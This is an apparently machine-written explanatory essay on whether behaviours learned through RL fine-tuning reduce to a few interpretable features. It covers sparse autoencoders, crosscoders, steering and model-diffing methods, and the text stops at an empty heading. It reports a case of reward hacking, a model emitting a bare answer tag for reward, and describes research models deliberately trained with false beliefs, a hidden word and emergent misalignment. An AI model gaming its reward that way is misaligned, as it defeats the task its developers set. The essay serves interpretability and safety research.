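# Do behaviours learned by reinforcement learning condense into small sets of features?

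## The claim and the concepts it rests on

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training. The model writes answers to prompts, a scoring rule gives each answer a reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights so that well-rewarded answers become more likely. Developers use it to improve models at mathematics and programming, to make them call external tools such as calculators or search engines, and to bring their answers closer to human preferences. It reliably raises the scores it targets, but how it changes the model's internal activity is much less well understood. Several research groups have tried to identify these changes by splitting that activity into components called features.

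Some studies report that surprisingly few features, sometimes only one, account for much of the change RL makes to a model. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) suggests, in its plans for future work, that if the behaviours RL instils "reliably condense into small feature sets", developers could control a model while it runs by adjusting those features. They could also understand what they were adjusting, because a person can look up what each feature responds to. The paper's experiment covers a single pair of models, where amplifying one feature sharply raised the rate of correct tool calls.

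If a behaviour depended on a small set of features, a developer could turn them up or down in seconds, for one deployment and not another. The usual remedy for an unwanted behaviour is more training, which takes data and computing time and changes a great many weights in ways nobody can interpret. Developers could also monitor the features to detect the behaviour. Oversight of AI agents now relies heavily on monitors that read an agent's actions and written reasoning, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties such monitoring depends on are weakening. The features would at least provide a different kind of evidence, taken from inside the model.

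### What RL fine-tuning does

For a prompt $x$, a model with weights $\theta$ assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible output $y$. Training samples several outputs for the prompt and gives each a reward $r(x,y)$. It then subtracts a baseline $b(x)$, the average reward for that prompt, which leaves the advantage $a(x,y)$. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, train with the resulting update, the policy gradient. For one prompt with $N$ sampled outputs $y_1, \dots, y_N$, it changes the weights in proportion to an average over the samples:

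$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x), \qquad a_i = r(x,y_i) - b(x).$$

The gradient of the log-probability is the change in weights that would make output $y$ more likely. The advantage sets the size and direction of the step. Suppose the model answers a sum four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the baseline is 0.25, and the advantages are 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. The update raises the probability of the right answer and lowers the probability of the others. If all four answers had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would contribute nothing to the update. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) call GRPO the dominant algorithm for training reasoning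 models. GRPO also divides each advantage by the spread of rewards within the group and limits how far one update can go.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same log-probability gradient but trains on supplied outputs instead of sampling them from the model. It makes each token (a word or piece of a word) in the supplied output more likely, so it can pull a model towards text it would practically never have written. RL can reward only outputs the model already produces at least occasionally, which is one reason to expect it to change the model less.

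Reinforcement learning (RL) produces different kinds of behaviour, and *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has examples of three: output format, skill and disposition. The paper describes small models trained on mathematics with a reward that required a numerically correct answer inside a prescribed wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags. This reward trains both a format (the wrapper) and a skill (the arithmetic). On one problem, the base model (the model before RL) reached the right number, 7, but received no reward because it left out the tags. The RL model did essentially the same arithmetic and added them. A disposition is a general tendency in how a model goes about its task. The one that worries safety researchers most is reward hacking, which means earning reward by a route the designers did not intend. In one heavily trained run, the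 average answer to training prompts shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because the model had learned to output a bare answer tag. On new problems, it still wrote solutions of normal length.

A finding about format does not carry over to skills, still less to dispositions, without new evidence. A tag is a fixed string, so one or two features might well trigger it, whereas the answer in arithmetic depends on the problem.

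### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, represents each token as a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer uses these numbers to compute an update, then adds the update to them. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-3B, the small open model that Shportko and colleagues use, it has 2,048 numbers per token and runs through 36 layers.

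Most work on features assumes that a property of the text corresponds to a direction in this space. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, the form

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j,$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation vector, $w_j$ the direction for property $j$, and $\rho_j(x)$ the strength with which input $x$ has that property ("is written in French", say).

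A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably represents far more properties than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by letting directions overlap, an arrangement it named superposition. Shi and colleagues work through a case with three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. If one feature is active at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the original values exactly. If all three are equally active, however, the vectors cancel, and the result is the same as if none were active. Superposition therefore works as long as few features are active together. The method of reading the features also matters. With two features on a single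 line, each active 5% of the time, discarding negative readings recovers about 95% of the variance in each, while no linear readout can recover more than half.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the packing. The version Du and colleagues use has two steps:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}_k\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,\tilde{x} + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

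Here $\tilde{x}$ is the activation vector after rescaling. The encoder turns it into one score for each candidate feature, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum, in which each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a feature's direction and each entry of $z$ is its activation strength. Training pushes the rebuilt $\hat{x}$ towards the original. Researchers work out what each feature means after training, from the text on which it is active. The full collection of features is called the dictionary. In this study it held 12,288 features for a residual stream of 1,536 numbers, with 32 active at a time. It left about half of the variance in the activations unexplained, and no set of features drawn from the dictionary can capture that part. A crosscoder applies the same method to two models at once so that researchers can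 compare their features.

### Steering and ablation

A feature that fires during tool calls may not cause them. Intervening on the feature can show whether it does, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) ranks interventions among the most direct tests of whether a feature has any causal influence on the output.

Take a residual stream with three numbers per token and a dictionary of four features. "Tool call" has the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), "digits" (0, 1, 0), "question" (1, 0, 0) and "French" (0, 0, 1). On a certain token their strengths are 2, 3, 1 and 0, so the activation vector is

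$$h = 2\,(0.6, 0, 0.8) + 3\,(0, 1, 0) + 1\,(1, 0, 0) = (2.2,\; 3,\; 1.6).$$

Steering adds a chosen amount of a feature's direction to the vector while the model runs. Adding five units of "tool call", or (3, 0, 4), changes the vector to (5.2, 3, 5.6). Ablation subtracts the feature's current contribution, here (1.2, 0, 1.6), from the original vector and leaves (1, 3, 0). In both cases, the later layers carry on from the altered vector. Steering also raises the plain readout along the "French" direction from 1.6 to 5.6, although the text contains no French. Strongly steering one feature also changes the readouts of features whose directions overlap with it.

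The word "steering" also covers more than one operation. Du and colleagues add the same vector at every token, whether or not the feature is active there. Shportko and colleagues multiply the feature's existing strength by a factor $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \sum_{i \in S} (\alpha - 1)\, f_i\, d_i,$$

with $S$ the set of chosen features, $f_i$ the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its direction. In the toy case $\alpha = 3$ would raise "tool call" from 2 to 6, and $\alpha = 0$ would ablate it. On a token where the feature is silent, nothing happens at all. Their strongest single-feature result used $\alpha = 32$, which is a long way from anything the model does unaided.

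Steering tests whether adding a feature is enough to cause a behaviour, and ablation tests whether the model needs the feature to produce it. Either test can mislead when used alone. Strong steering may produce the behaviour through a mechanism the RL model never uses, and ablation may stop it by breaking something that many behaviours depend on.

### Four things people mean by a small change

Reports that RL makes a "sparse" or "localised" change count at least four different things.

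Some studies count the weights that RL changes. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, studied ten models and seven training algorithms and found that RL had altered only 5% to 30% of the parameters. Rounding explains part of this sparsity. Models usually compute in BF16, a coarse 16-bit number format, in which a weight changes only when an update exceeds roughly 1/256 of its size. For a weight of 0.02 that threshold is about 0.00008, while a typical RL update is closer to 0.000003. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights look unchanged after any one step, although about 99% receive a non-zero gradient. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise traced the sparsity in a 30-billion-parameter model to the conversion into BF16 rather than the underlying update. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), however, argues that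 RL has a real bias towards changing certain weights, which rounding only amplifies. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the sparsity declines as training continues.

The dispute hardly matters for the question of features, because changing a few weights can still have a wide effect. The three-by-three identity matrix is two-thirds zeros, yet adding it to a layer's weights can shift activations in any direction. Mukherjee and colleagues found that real RL updates are also sparse but nearly full rank.

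Other studies count dimensions in activation space. Sinii and colleagues froze a model's weights and used RL to train only a constant vector added to the residual stream. One vector per layer can match full RL fine-tuning on mathematics, and in Qwen2.5-Math-7B a single vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap. The newest evidence comes from image generators. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) used fixed vectors to recover 90.0% to 96.3% of RL's reward gain in six models. They fitted those vectors to imitate the RL model's output. When they instead added the average change that RL had made to the activations, they recovered only 21.5% of the gain in text rendering, compared with 94.4% using fitted vectors. Finding a simple vector that reproduces RL's gain is therefore weak evidence about what RL itself did.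 A single direction can also combine many features. If a dictionary's features lie along the axes, the vector (1, 1, 1) combines three of them, and a direction in a 2,048-dimensional space could combine hundreds.

The conditional about control concerns dictionary features. Du and colleagues tracked 12,288 of them across 13 checkpoints of a training run and found that about ten changed substantially. That count depends on the threshold for "substantial". About 28% of the set of active features turned over during the same run, so smaller changes affected many more features than those ten.

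The last group counts tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared the next-token probabilities of base and RL models at each position in a text. The probabilities were almost identical at more than 83% of positions with one RL training recipe, and at more than 98% with a more conservative one. SFT produced differences at many more positions. The team then had the base model write, with the RL model choosing the token only where their probabilities differed strongly. On a set of competition problems, letting the RL model choose about 4% of the tokens raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, the RL model's own accuracy. When the RL model wrote and the base model chose 5% of the tokens, accuracy fell back to 8%. This is strong evidence that a few token choices matter most, but it doesn't show how many features go into each choice or whether the same features are at work in all of them.

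### Sparse does not mean small

In this literature, "sparse" describes how many features are active on each token, and "small" describes how many are involved in total. A tool call might be six tokens long: an opening tag, a bracket, the tool's name, an argument, a closing bracket and a closing tag. If each token activates exactly one feature, and a different one each time, the activations could not be sparser, but the behaviour uses six features. A call with more arguments would use more. The reverse also occurs, since a single feature that fires on every token is a very small set but is not sparse.

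The researcher sets the sparsity, or how many features can be active per token, in advance. Shportko and colleagues trained dictionaries of 8,192 or 16,384 features and allowed 45, 90 or 160 to be active at once. Even at 45 per token, a thousand tokens allow 45,000 activations, enough for every feature in the larger dictionary to be active more than twice. Only an experiment can show whether a behaviour depends on a small set of features, and the six-token call shows how an experiment can mislead. A language model generates each token based on the preceding ones, so once steering one feature has forced the opening tag, the other five features may activate without steering. The steered feature would then seem to produce the whole behaviour when it only starts it. Ablating that feature would be just as misleading, because removing the opening tag could also prevent the rest of the call.

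### The parts that need separate evidence

Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels, from the presence of some information in the activations to an account that correctly predicts what the network will do under new interventions. Evidence for a claim at one level does not necessarily support claims at the others. Changing behaviour by steering, for example, does not establish that the dictionary has found a direction the network itself uses. The conditional about RL and control mixes claims at several levels, which are separated below.

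- The features have to belong to the model. A dictionary always returns features, and some may owe more to its size and training settings than to the network it describes.
- The set has to be small by a stated count, with a stated threshold for leaving a feature out.
- The set has to carry the behaviour. Adding it to the base model should reproduce most of what RL changed, and ablating it in the RL model should remove most of it.
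- RL has to be responsible. A feature may have been present and working in the base model all along, and a better prompt or some SFT might have strengthened it just as well.
- All this has to hold reliably, with a new dictionary, another training run, a different task and a larger model.

Shportko and colleagues, who state the conditional, acknowledge that their paper is weakest on the last point. They tested each steering setting on 40 prompts and did not repeat the best result on a new sample. They also measured a propensity, how often the model emits a correct tool call under one fixed prompt, and did not test how well the base model could do with careful prompting alone.

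## Feature: how dictionaries find what training changed

Features from an SAE trained on the base model can't be compared directly with features from another SAE trained on the RL model. The numbering in each SAE's dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 2,026 in one has no relation to feature 2,026 in the other, and the two SAEs may have divided up the same activity differently. Model diffing, the study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model, therefore uses either one dictionary that covers both models or a dictionary of the difference between them. Every such method assumes something about what a change looks like, and some of these assumptions produce features that seem to belong to only one model, regardless of what the training did.

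### The crosscoder and its scores

A crosscoder reads the activations of both models on the same token and computes one strength for each feature:

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(e_j^{B}\cdot h^{B} + e_j^{T}\cdot h^{T} + b_j\right).$$

Here $h^B$ and $h^T$ are the activation vectors of the base model and the tuned model, $e_j^B$ and $e_j^T$ are the encoder's weights for feature $j$, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The decoder rebuilds each vector with its own directions, $\hat h^{B} = \sum_j f_j d_j^{B}$ and $\hat h^{T} = \sum_j f_j d_j^{T}$, plus a constant. Each feature has one strength, shared by both models, and a separate direction for each model. The length of a direction shows how strongly the feature contributes to that model's reconstruction, so a feature whose base-model direction has length zero contributes nothing to the base model's reconstruction. Early crosscoder work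 took such features to be concepts that fine-tuning had introduced.

The loss, in the form used by Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, combines two reconstruction errors with a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h^{B}-\hat h^{B}\rVert^2 + \lVert h^{T}-\hat h^{T}\rVert^2 + \beta \sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{B}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{T}\rVert\right).$$

The crosscoder's L1 penalty multiplies each active feature's strength by the sum of its two lengths. Summing the lengths pushes small ones to zero much harder than an ordinary SAE penalty would. For example, if a feature has length 1 in the tuned model and 0.1 in the base model, deleting its base direction lowers the sum by 0.1. An ordinary SAE penalty would use the length of the two directions joined into one vector, which is $\sqrt{1^2+0.1^2} \approx 1.005$, and the same deletion would lower that length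 by only 0.005.

Several scores turn the two lengths into a verdict on which model a feature belongs to. The normalised relative norm divides the length in the tuned model by the sum of both:

$$\mathrm{NRN}_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^{T}\rVert}{\lVert d_j^{B}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{T}\rVert}.$$

Suppose a feature has the direction (0.3, 0.4) in the base model and (0.9, 1.2) in the RL model. Shi, Han and colleagues measure length by adding absolute values, which gives 0.7 and 2.1, so the score is 2.1/2.8 = 0.75. With ordinary lengths, 0.5 and 1.5, the score is also 0.75. Shportko and colleagues use the log norm ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths, here ln(1.5/0.5) ≈ 1.10. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses a third score, the relative norm difference. It divides the gap between the lengths by the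 larger of them, adds 1 and halves the result, which gives ½(1 + 1/1.5) ≈ 0.83 here.

| Length in base model | Length in tuned model | Normalised relative norm | Log norm ratio | Relative norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.61 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +∞ | 1 |

The same cut-off means different things on different scales. Minder and colleagues count a feature as belonging only to the tuned model if it scores 0.9 or higher on their scale, which includes features whose length in the base model is up to a fifth of their length in the tuned model.

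None of these scores uses the strength $f_j$, because the two models share it. If RL made an old feature fire on new inputs, the crosscoder might represent this as a new feature, and Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish the two cases. This is a problem for studying RL, because one of the main hypotheses is that RL strengthens existing features.

### Shared features that look exclusive

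Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and checked whether the features that looked exclusive to the chat model really were. They describe two ways the L1 penalty can make a feature look exclusive when it isn't.

In complete shrinkage, a feature is present in both models but weaker in the base model. The penalty drives its base direction to zero, and the base model's share of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error. In latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for feature), the base model's share ends up in other features instead. Suppose both models represent a concept at strength 2 along a direction of length 1. One shared feature has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. Two exclusive features, one for each model, have a total penalty of 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1) = 4 and reconstruct the activations equally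 well. The loss is therefore the same whether the dictionary learns one shared concept or what looks like one concept lost from the base model and another gained by the chat model.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take the direction of a supposedly exclusive feature and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{B} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{T} - h^{B}(x_i)\right\rVert^2 .$$

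They fit $\beta_j^{T}$ to the tuned model in the same way and take the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^B/\beta_j^T$. In a simplified case where the feature is either on or off, $\beta$ equals the concept's strength times the share of the feature's active tokens on which the concept is present. Suppose the feature fires on 100 tokens, and the tuned model represents the concept at strength 2 on all of them, while the base model does so on only 60. Then $\beta^T = 2$, $\beta^B = 1.2$ and $\nu = 0.6$, so the feature is far from exclusive to the tuned model, even if its base direction has length zero. Repeating the fit on the reconstruction error alone reveals shrinkage, and repeating it on the reconstruction reveals decoupling.

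Most of the 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model in the L1 crosscoder failed this check. The results of a causal test were consistent with this. Minder and colleagues added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured how close the next-token probabilities came to the chat model's own. Adding the half of the features with the most exclusive norm scores brought the probabilities no closer than adding the other half, and sometimes left them further away.

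A different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, removed most of the problem. It ranks all features across a batch of tokens by strength times summed length and keeps a fixed number of them, with no penalty on length. Replacing one shared feature with two exclusive ones would therefore use two of those places instead of one. With this rule, the top-scoring half of the features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model over the early tokens of a response, and the bottom half closed 6%. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in models fine-tuned with RL for reasoning and for medicine, so the warning applies to RL as well as to chat training.

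BatchTopK is also biased, towards shared features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it is chosen over an exclusive feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. Giving each model a separate budget removed this bias, but the additional exclusive features showed decoupling, and the number that passed the check did not rise.

### Features reserved for one model

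Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, wanted to counter the bias towards shared features. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder splits the dictionary before training into features for one model ($I_T$), features for the other ($I_B$) and shared features ($I_S$). A mask keeps the weights that would connect a reserved feature to the wrong model at zero. Apart from a term that revives unused features, the loss is

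$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\lVert h^{T} - \!\!\sum_{j\in I_T\cup I_S}\!\! f_j d_j^{T}\Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert h^{B} - \!\!\sum_{j\in I_B\cup I_S}\!\! f_j d_j^{B}\Big\rVert^2 .$$

Errors in rebuilding the base model now have no influence on the features in $I_T$, so nothing pulls those features towards being shared.

Jiralerspong and Bricken built the method to compare models of different architectures, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In an ordinary crosscoder for that pair, the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, so their weight on Qwen was still roughly an eighth of their weight on Llama. To test the method, they simulated two models with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model. The masked crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary one, particularly when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts,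 but it generally also returned more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts wrongly placed in a reserved partition, and others matched no concept.

Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that in a safety audit, missing a difference is worse than raising a false alarm. Accepting false alarms to miss fewer differences is reasonable when a person will check each candidate. It is less useful for counting the features RL changed, because the researcher chooses the number of exclusive features in advance. Shportko and colleagues reserved at most 10% of the features for each model. At that setting, a dictionary of 8,192 features had 819 that could write only to the RL model, 819 that could write only to the base model and 6,554 shared ones. The log norm ratio of the reserved features is plus or minus infinity by construction, and would be even if the two models were identical.

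The mask also shapes the geometry of the dictionary. Shportko and colleagues found that the features reserved for the RL model formed a distinct cluster, with 98% of their nearest neighbours coming from the same partition. In an ordinary crosscoder with matching settings, the figure for the 819 features that leaned most towards the RL model was 16%, not far above the 10% expected by chance. They conclude that the mask causes the separation. The cluster is therefore poor evidence that RL itself created a separate region for tool use.

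The dictionary alone can't show that a reserved feature is exclusive to one model, so a separate test is needed. Jiralerspong and Bricken fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, use it to transfer the feature's direction, and steer both models. A language model then rates the similarity of their resulting behaviour from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. Features from the masked partitions received the maximum score of 5 more often than the most lopsided features of an ordinary crosscoder. A base model and its RL version are much more alike than Llama and Qwen, so a high score for that pair would be harder to get and more informative.

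### The Delta-Crosscoder and its ten test models

Narrow fine-tuning can alter behaviour a great deal while hardly moving the activations. Suppose the base model's vector on some token is (10, 0) and the tuned model's is (10, 1). A crosscoder that ignores the second coordinate has a squared error of 1 out of a total of 201, about 0.5%. It has also missed the entire difference. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss for the difference itself, $\Delta = h^T - h^B$:

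$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert \Delta - \sum_{j\notin I_S} f_j\,(d_j^{T}-d_j^{B})\Big\rVert^2 .$$

The sum leaves out the shared features, which make up 20% of the dictionary, so only the other features can account for the difference. The shared features are allowed more activations per token so that they can cover what the models have in common. The training text also includes answers that each model wrote to general prompts, and both models process both sets of answers. This makes differences in behaviour show up in the activations, even if no one knows what the fine-tuning was about.

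Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models deliberately trained to have quirks. For each model, they took the three non-shared features with the most extreme relative norms, steered with them, and read the text that activated them most. A model counted as a success if at least one feature passed.

| Trained behaviour | Models | Effect of steering with the recovered features |
|---|---|---|
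| Belief in a false fact (a Kansas abortion vote, cake baking) | 2 | The model raises the topic unprompted, and the base model endorses the false claim |
| Hiding the word "gold" while giving hints | 1 | More caution and riddle-like hints, but not the word itself |
| Emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad advice leads to broadly harmful behaviour | 6 | One feature raises or lowers harmful advice, and another controls refusals |
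| A liking for cats, learned from number sequences | 1 | Weak effects on general prompts, and clearer ones when the question is about favourite animals |

The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, compared with six for a crosscoder that had designated shared features but no difference term. A BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active features succeeded on four. For the version with 200, the paper reports five successes in one passage and four in another. The advantage over earlier crosscoders looks real, but "success" covers quite different results. Steering with the false-fact features produced the trained belief, while steering with the cat feature made the base model express fondness for dogs and elephants as well as cats.

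None of the ten models is described as trained with RL. The false-fact models were trained by SFT on synthetic documents, and the descriptions of the others don't mention a reward. Shportko and colleagues consider the Delta-Crosscoder a promising way to get the fidelity that run-time control would need, but its published results don't include the kind of case they have in mind.

Kassem and colleagues also compared a model with an identical copy of itself, a control that few studies of this type include. All non-shared features had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, and none passed the steering test. This is good evidence that the method does not invent differences, but the margin may be thin. In a run on a fine-tuned model, the most extreme feature reached a value printed as 52.5, which presumably means 0.525 on a scale from 0 to 1. If so, that feature is far from exclusive to one model,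 and can be identified only by its rank and its effect under steering.

The number of features also depended partly on the dictionary's size. With about 20,000 features or fewer, one or two usually dominated. When Kassem and colleagues enlarged a dictionary to about 114,000, they found around six related features, each tied to a different harmful behaviour.

### Three models, or thirteen checkpoints

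Comparing RL with SFT takes three models. Two separate crosscoders, one for base and RL and another for base and SFT, run into the numbering problem again. Shi, Han and colleagues instead trained a single crosscoder on the base, SFT and RL models together, with three directions per feature and a loss that sums over all three. Their model attribution score for the RL model is

$$\mathrm{MAS}_R = \frac{\lVert d_j^{R}\rVert_1}{\lVert d_j^{O}\rVert_1+\lVert d_j^{S}\rVert_1+\lVert d_j^{R}\rVert_1},$$

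where $O$, $S$ and $R$ stand for the original base model, the SFT model and the RL model, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up absolute values. If the earlier feature has the direction (0.4, 0.3) in the SFT model, the three lengths are 0.7, 0.7 and 2.1, and the scores are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The feature leans towards the RL model. A feature that both kinds of training added in equal measure would score 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Anyone looking only for scores near 1 would overlook it, although it is just what a search for the common effects of fine-tuning should find.

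This crosscoder uses the L1 penalty, summed over three lengths, so the shrinkage and decoupling that Minder and colleagues found can occur here too, possibly to different degrees in the SFT and RL models. Exclusive features found with this loss need the $\nu$ check before their count can support a claim about training.

Shi, Han and colleagues also needed a separate feature strength for each model, which a crosscoder does not normally provide. They fed the encoder one model's activations at a time and compared the results, but the encoder had been trained on the sum of both models' contributions. If a feature receives 0.9 from the RL model and 0.5 from the base model, and its constant is −0.6, its normal strength is 0.8. Fed separately, the RL model gives 0.3 and the base model gives 0, because the full constant is applied to each contribution. A feature can therefore appear inactive in the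 base model even though that model contributes to it.

Du and colleagues compared thirteen checkpoints, including the base model, using an ordinary SAE. They pooled the activations from every checkpoint, trained one dictionary on the pool, froze it and encoded each checkpoint with it. Feature 4,974 is therefore the same direction throughout training, while its strengths can differ between checkpoints. They score each feature by its drift in mean activation, $\Delta_f = \bar a_f(T) - \bar a_f(0)$, the average strength at the last checkpoint minus the average in the base model. If a feature has strengths 0, 0, 0.4 and 0 on four prompts before RL and 0.3, 0, 0.5 and 0.4 afterwards, its mean rises from 0.1 to 0.3, giving a drift of +0.2, and it fires on three prompts instead of one. A feature that still fired on only one prompt, at strength 1.2, would have the same drift, so they also record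 firing rates.

The frozen dictionary handles old features that become stronger, which crosscoders handle badly, but it assumes that feature directions stay fixed. If RL rotated a feature, the dictionary would show one feature fading while another grew, or would leave the change in its reconstruction error. Pooling also underrepresents features that appear late in training. If all checkpoints supply equal amounts of data, a feature present only in the final model appears in a thirteenth of it. The main drift measurements come from the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer, so they miss features that become active only during the answer.

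Drift also has no fixed scale. In a comparison across layers, Du and colleagues report a largest drift of 0.060 at layer 27, but elsewhere they report a drift of +0.47 for feature 4,974 at what is apparently the same layer. Drift values from different dictionaries or runs can't be compared without a common unit.

### Dictionaries of the difference

Another option is to train the dictionary on the difference between the two models' activations. In a two-week project described on the AI Alignment Forum, Jacob and Santiago ran the same text through the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, subtracted one model's layer 13 activations from the other's, and trained a BatchTopK SAE with about 18,000 features on the result. Subtraction removes whatever the models have in common, so the whole dictionary is used to represent what changed.

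Subtraction also discards the starting point. The difference is two units of a feature's direction whether training raises an old feature from strength 1 to 3 or creates a new one at strength 2, so the dictionary cannot distinguish these cases. No attribution score applies either, since every feature belongs to the change by definition. Jacob and Santiago instead rank features by effect. They pick a token where the two models' predictions differ sharply and calculate how quickly the gap would shrink if they added a little of each feature to the base model. In one refusal, steering with the top-ranked feature halved the gap. Another feature suppressed a phrase, cutting completions ending in "or concerns" from 42% to 2% in a model that joined the base model's early layers to the chat model's later ones. Jacob and Santiago call the findings preliminary.

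Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, model the change in computation instead of the change in activations. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Hu and colleagues keep the tuned model's attention, put the base model's MLP back, and train a small sparse network $T$ beside it to supply what is missing:

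$$\hat h_{\text{out}} = \hat h' + \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(\hat h') + T(\hat h').$$

Here $\hat h'$ is the residual stream after attention. If the base MLP writes (1, 2) where the tuned MLP would write (1, 2.5), the adapter has to write (0, 0.5). The training loss penalises active features and any mismatch with the tuned model's activations and output probabilities. Because the difference is much simpler than the full computation, the adapters need only 0.1 to 10 active features per token in each layer, compared with 20 to 200 for networks that replace a whole MLP.

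As with subtraction, every feature is specific to fine-tuning by construction. Hu and colleagues point out that a feature may still reflect something superficial, such as a slight change in the direction or size of an old MLP output. Changes in attention also affect the output, but they never enter the dictionary because the replacement model copies the tuned model's attention. For the 7-billion-parameter pair, the base model's top choice of next token differed from the tuned model's 39.2% of the time. Giving the base MLPs all the tuned model's other weights reduced this to 28.5% before any adapter feature contributed. The tuned model in that pair learned from samples written by a stronger reasoning model, which is SFT, not RL.

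### Training text and unexplained variance

Training a dictionary on text that displays the behaviour under study can make its reconstructions produce more of that behaviour in the model. Shportko and colleagues trained their crosscoders on 40,000 samples of general web text and 40,000 examples of tool-use instructions and outputs. When they replaced the models' activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions, without any steering, correct tool use rose from 19% to 50.1% in the RL model and from 0% to 6.8% in the base model, averaged across 48 crosscoders.

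A perfect reconstruction would have changed nothing, so the dictionary was adding or removing something. Shportko and colleagues suggest that limiting the number of active features removes noise that interfered with tool calls, and that joint training spread part of the tool-use ability into the shared features, which passed it on to the base model. A simpler possibility is that a dictionary whose training text was half tool use shifts activations towards those typical of tool use. All 48 crosscoders were trained on the same mix of text, so the comparison cannot separate these explanations. Whichever is right, the fair baseline for steering through a reconstruction is the reconstructed model without steering, not the original model.

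As a control, Kassem and colleagues retrained their dictionaries without the fine-tuning data in two of their settings, and recovered features with much the same effects. The retraining text still included the tuned model's own answers to general prompts, but nobody had selected those answers to show the behaviour.

The part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct causes the opposite problem, because attribution scores and ablation both miss any of RL's change that lies there. In the Delta-Crosscoder tests, this part was 20% to 28% of the variance. In the frozen SAE, it grew from 52.1% to 53.9% during RL, so the dictionary fitted the trained model slightly worse. These figures don't measure how much behaviour is missing, since a small shift in the activations can have large effects.

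Minder and colleagues measured how much of the difference in behaviour between a base model and its chat version a crosscoder's features capture. Using all the features to move the base model's activations towards the chat model's closed 59% of the gap in next-token predictions over full responses. They then kept the base model's reconstruction and swapped in only the chat model's reconstruction error, the part that no feature describes. This closed slightly more of the gap over full responses than the features had. On the first few tokens, however, the features closed 78% of the gap, and the error closed less than half as much. Researchers who test only how responses begin, for example by checking for an opening tag, could therefore conclude that the dictionary has captured the behaviour when its features miss much of the rest of the response.

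## Small: one feature in a tool-using model

The most striking report of a small feature set concerns tool calls. Shportko and colleagues amplified one feature at one layer of a model trained to call tools, and correct tool calls rose by 65 percentage points. However, a tool call begins with a fixed opening tag, and a dictionary can look more complete than it is for this kind of behaviour.

### The models and the dictionaries

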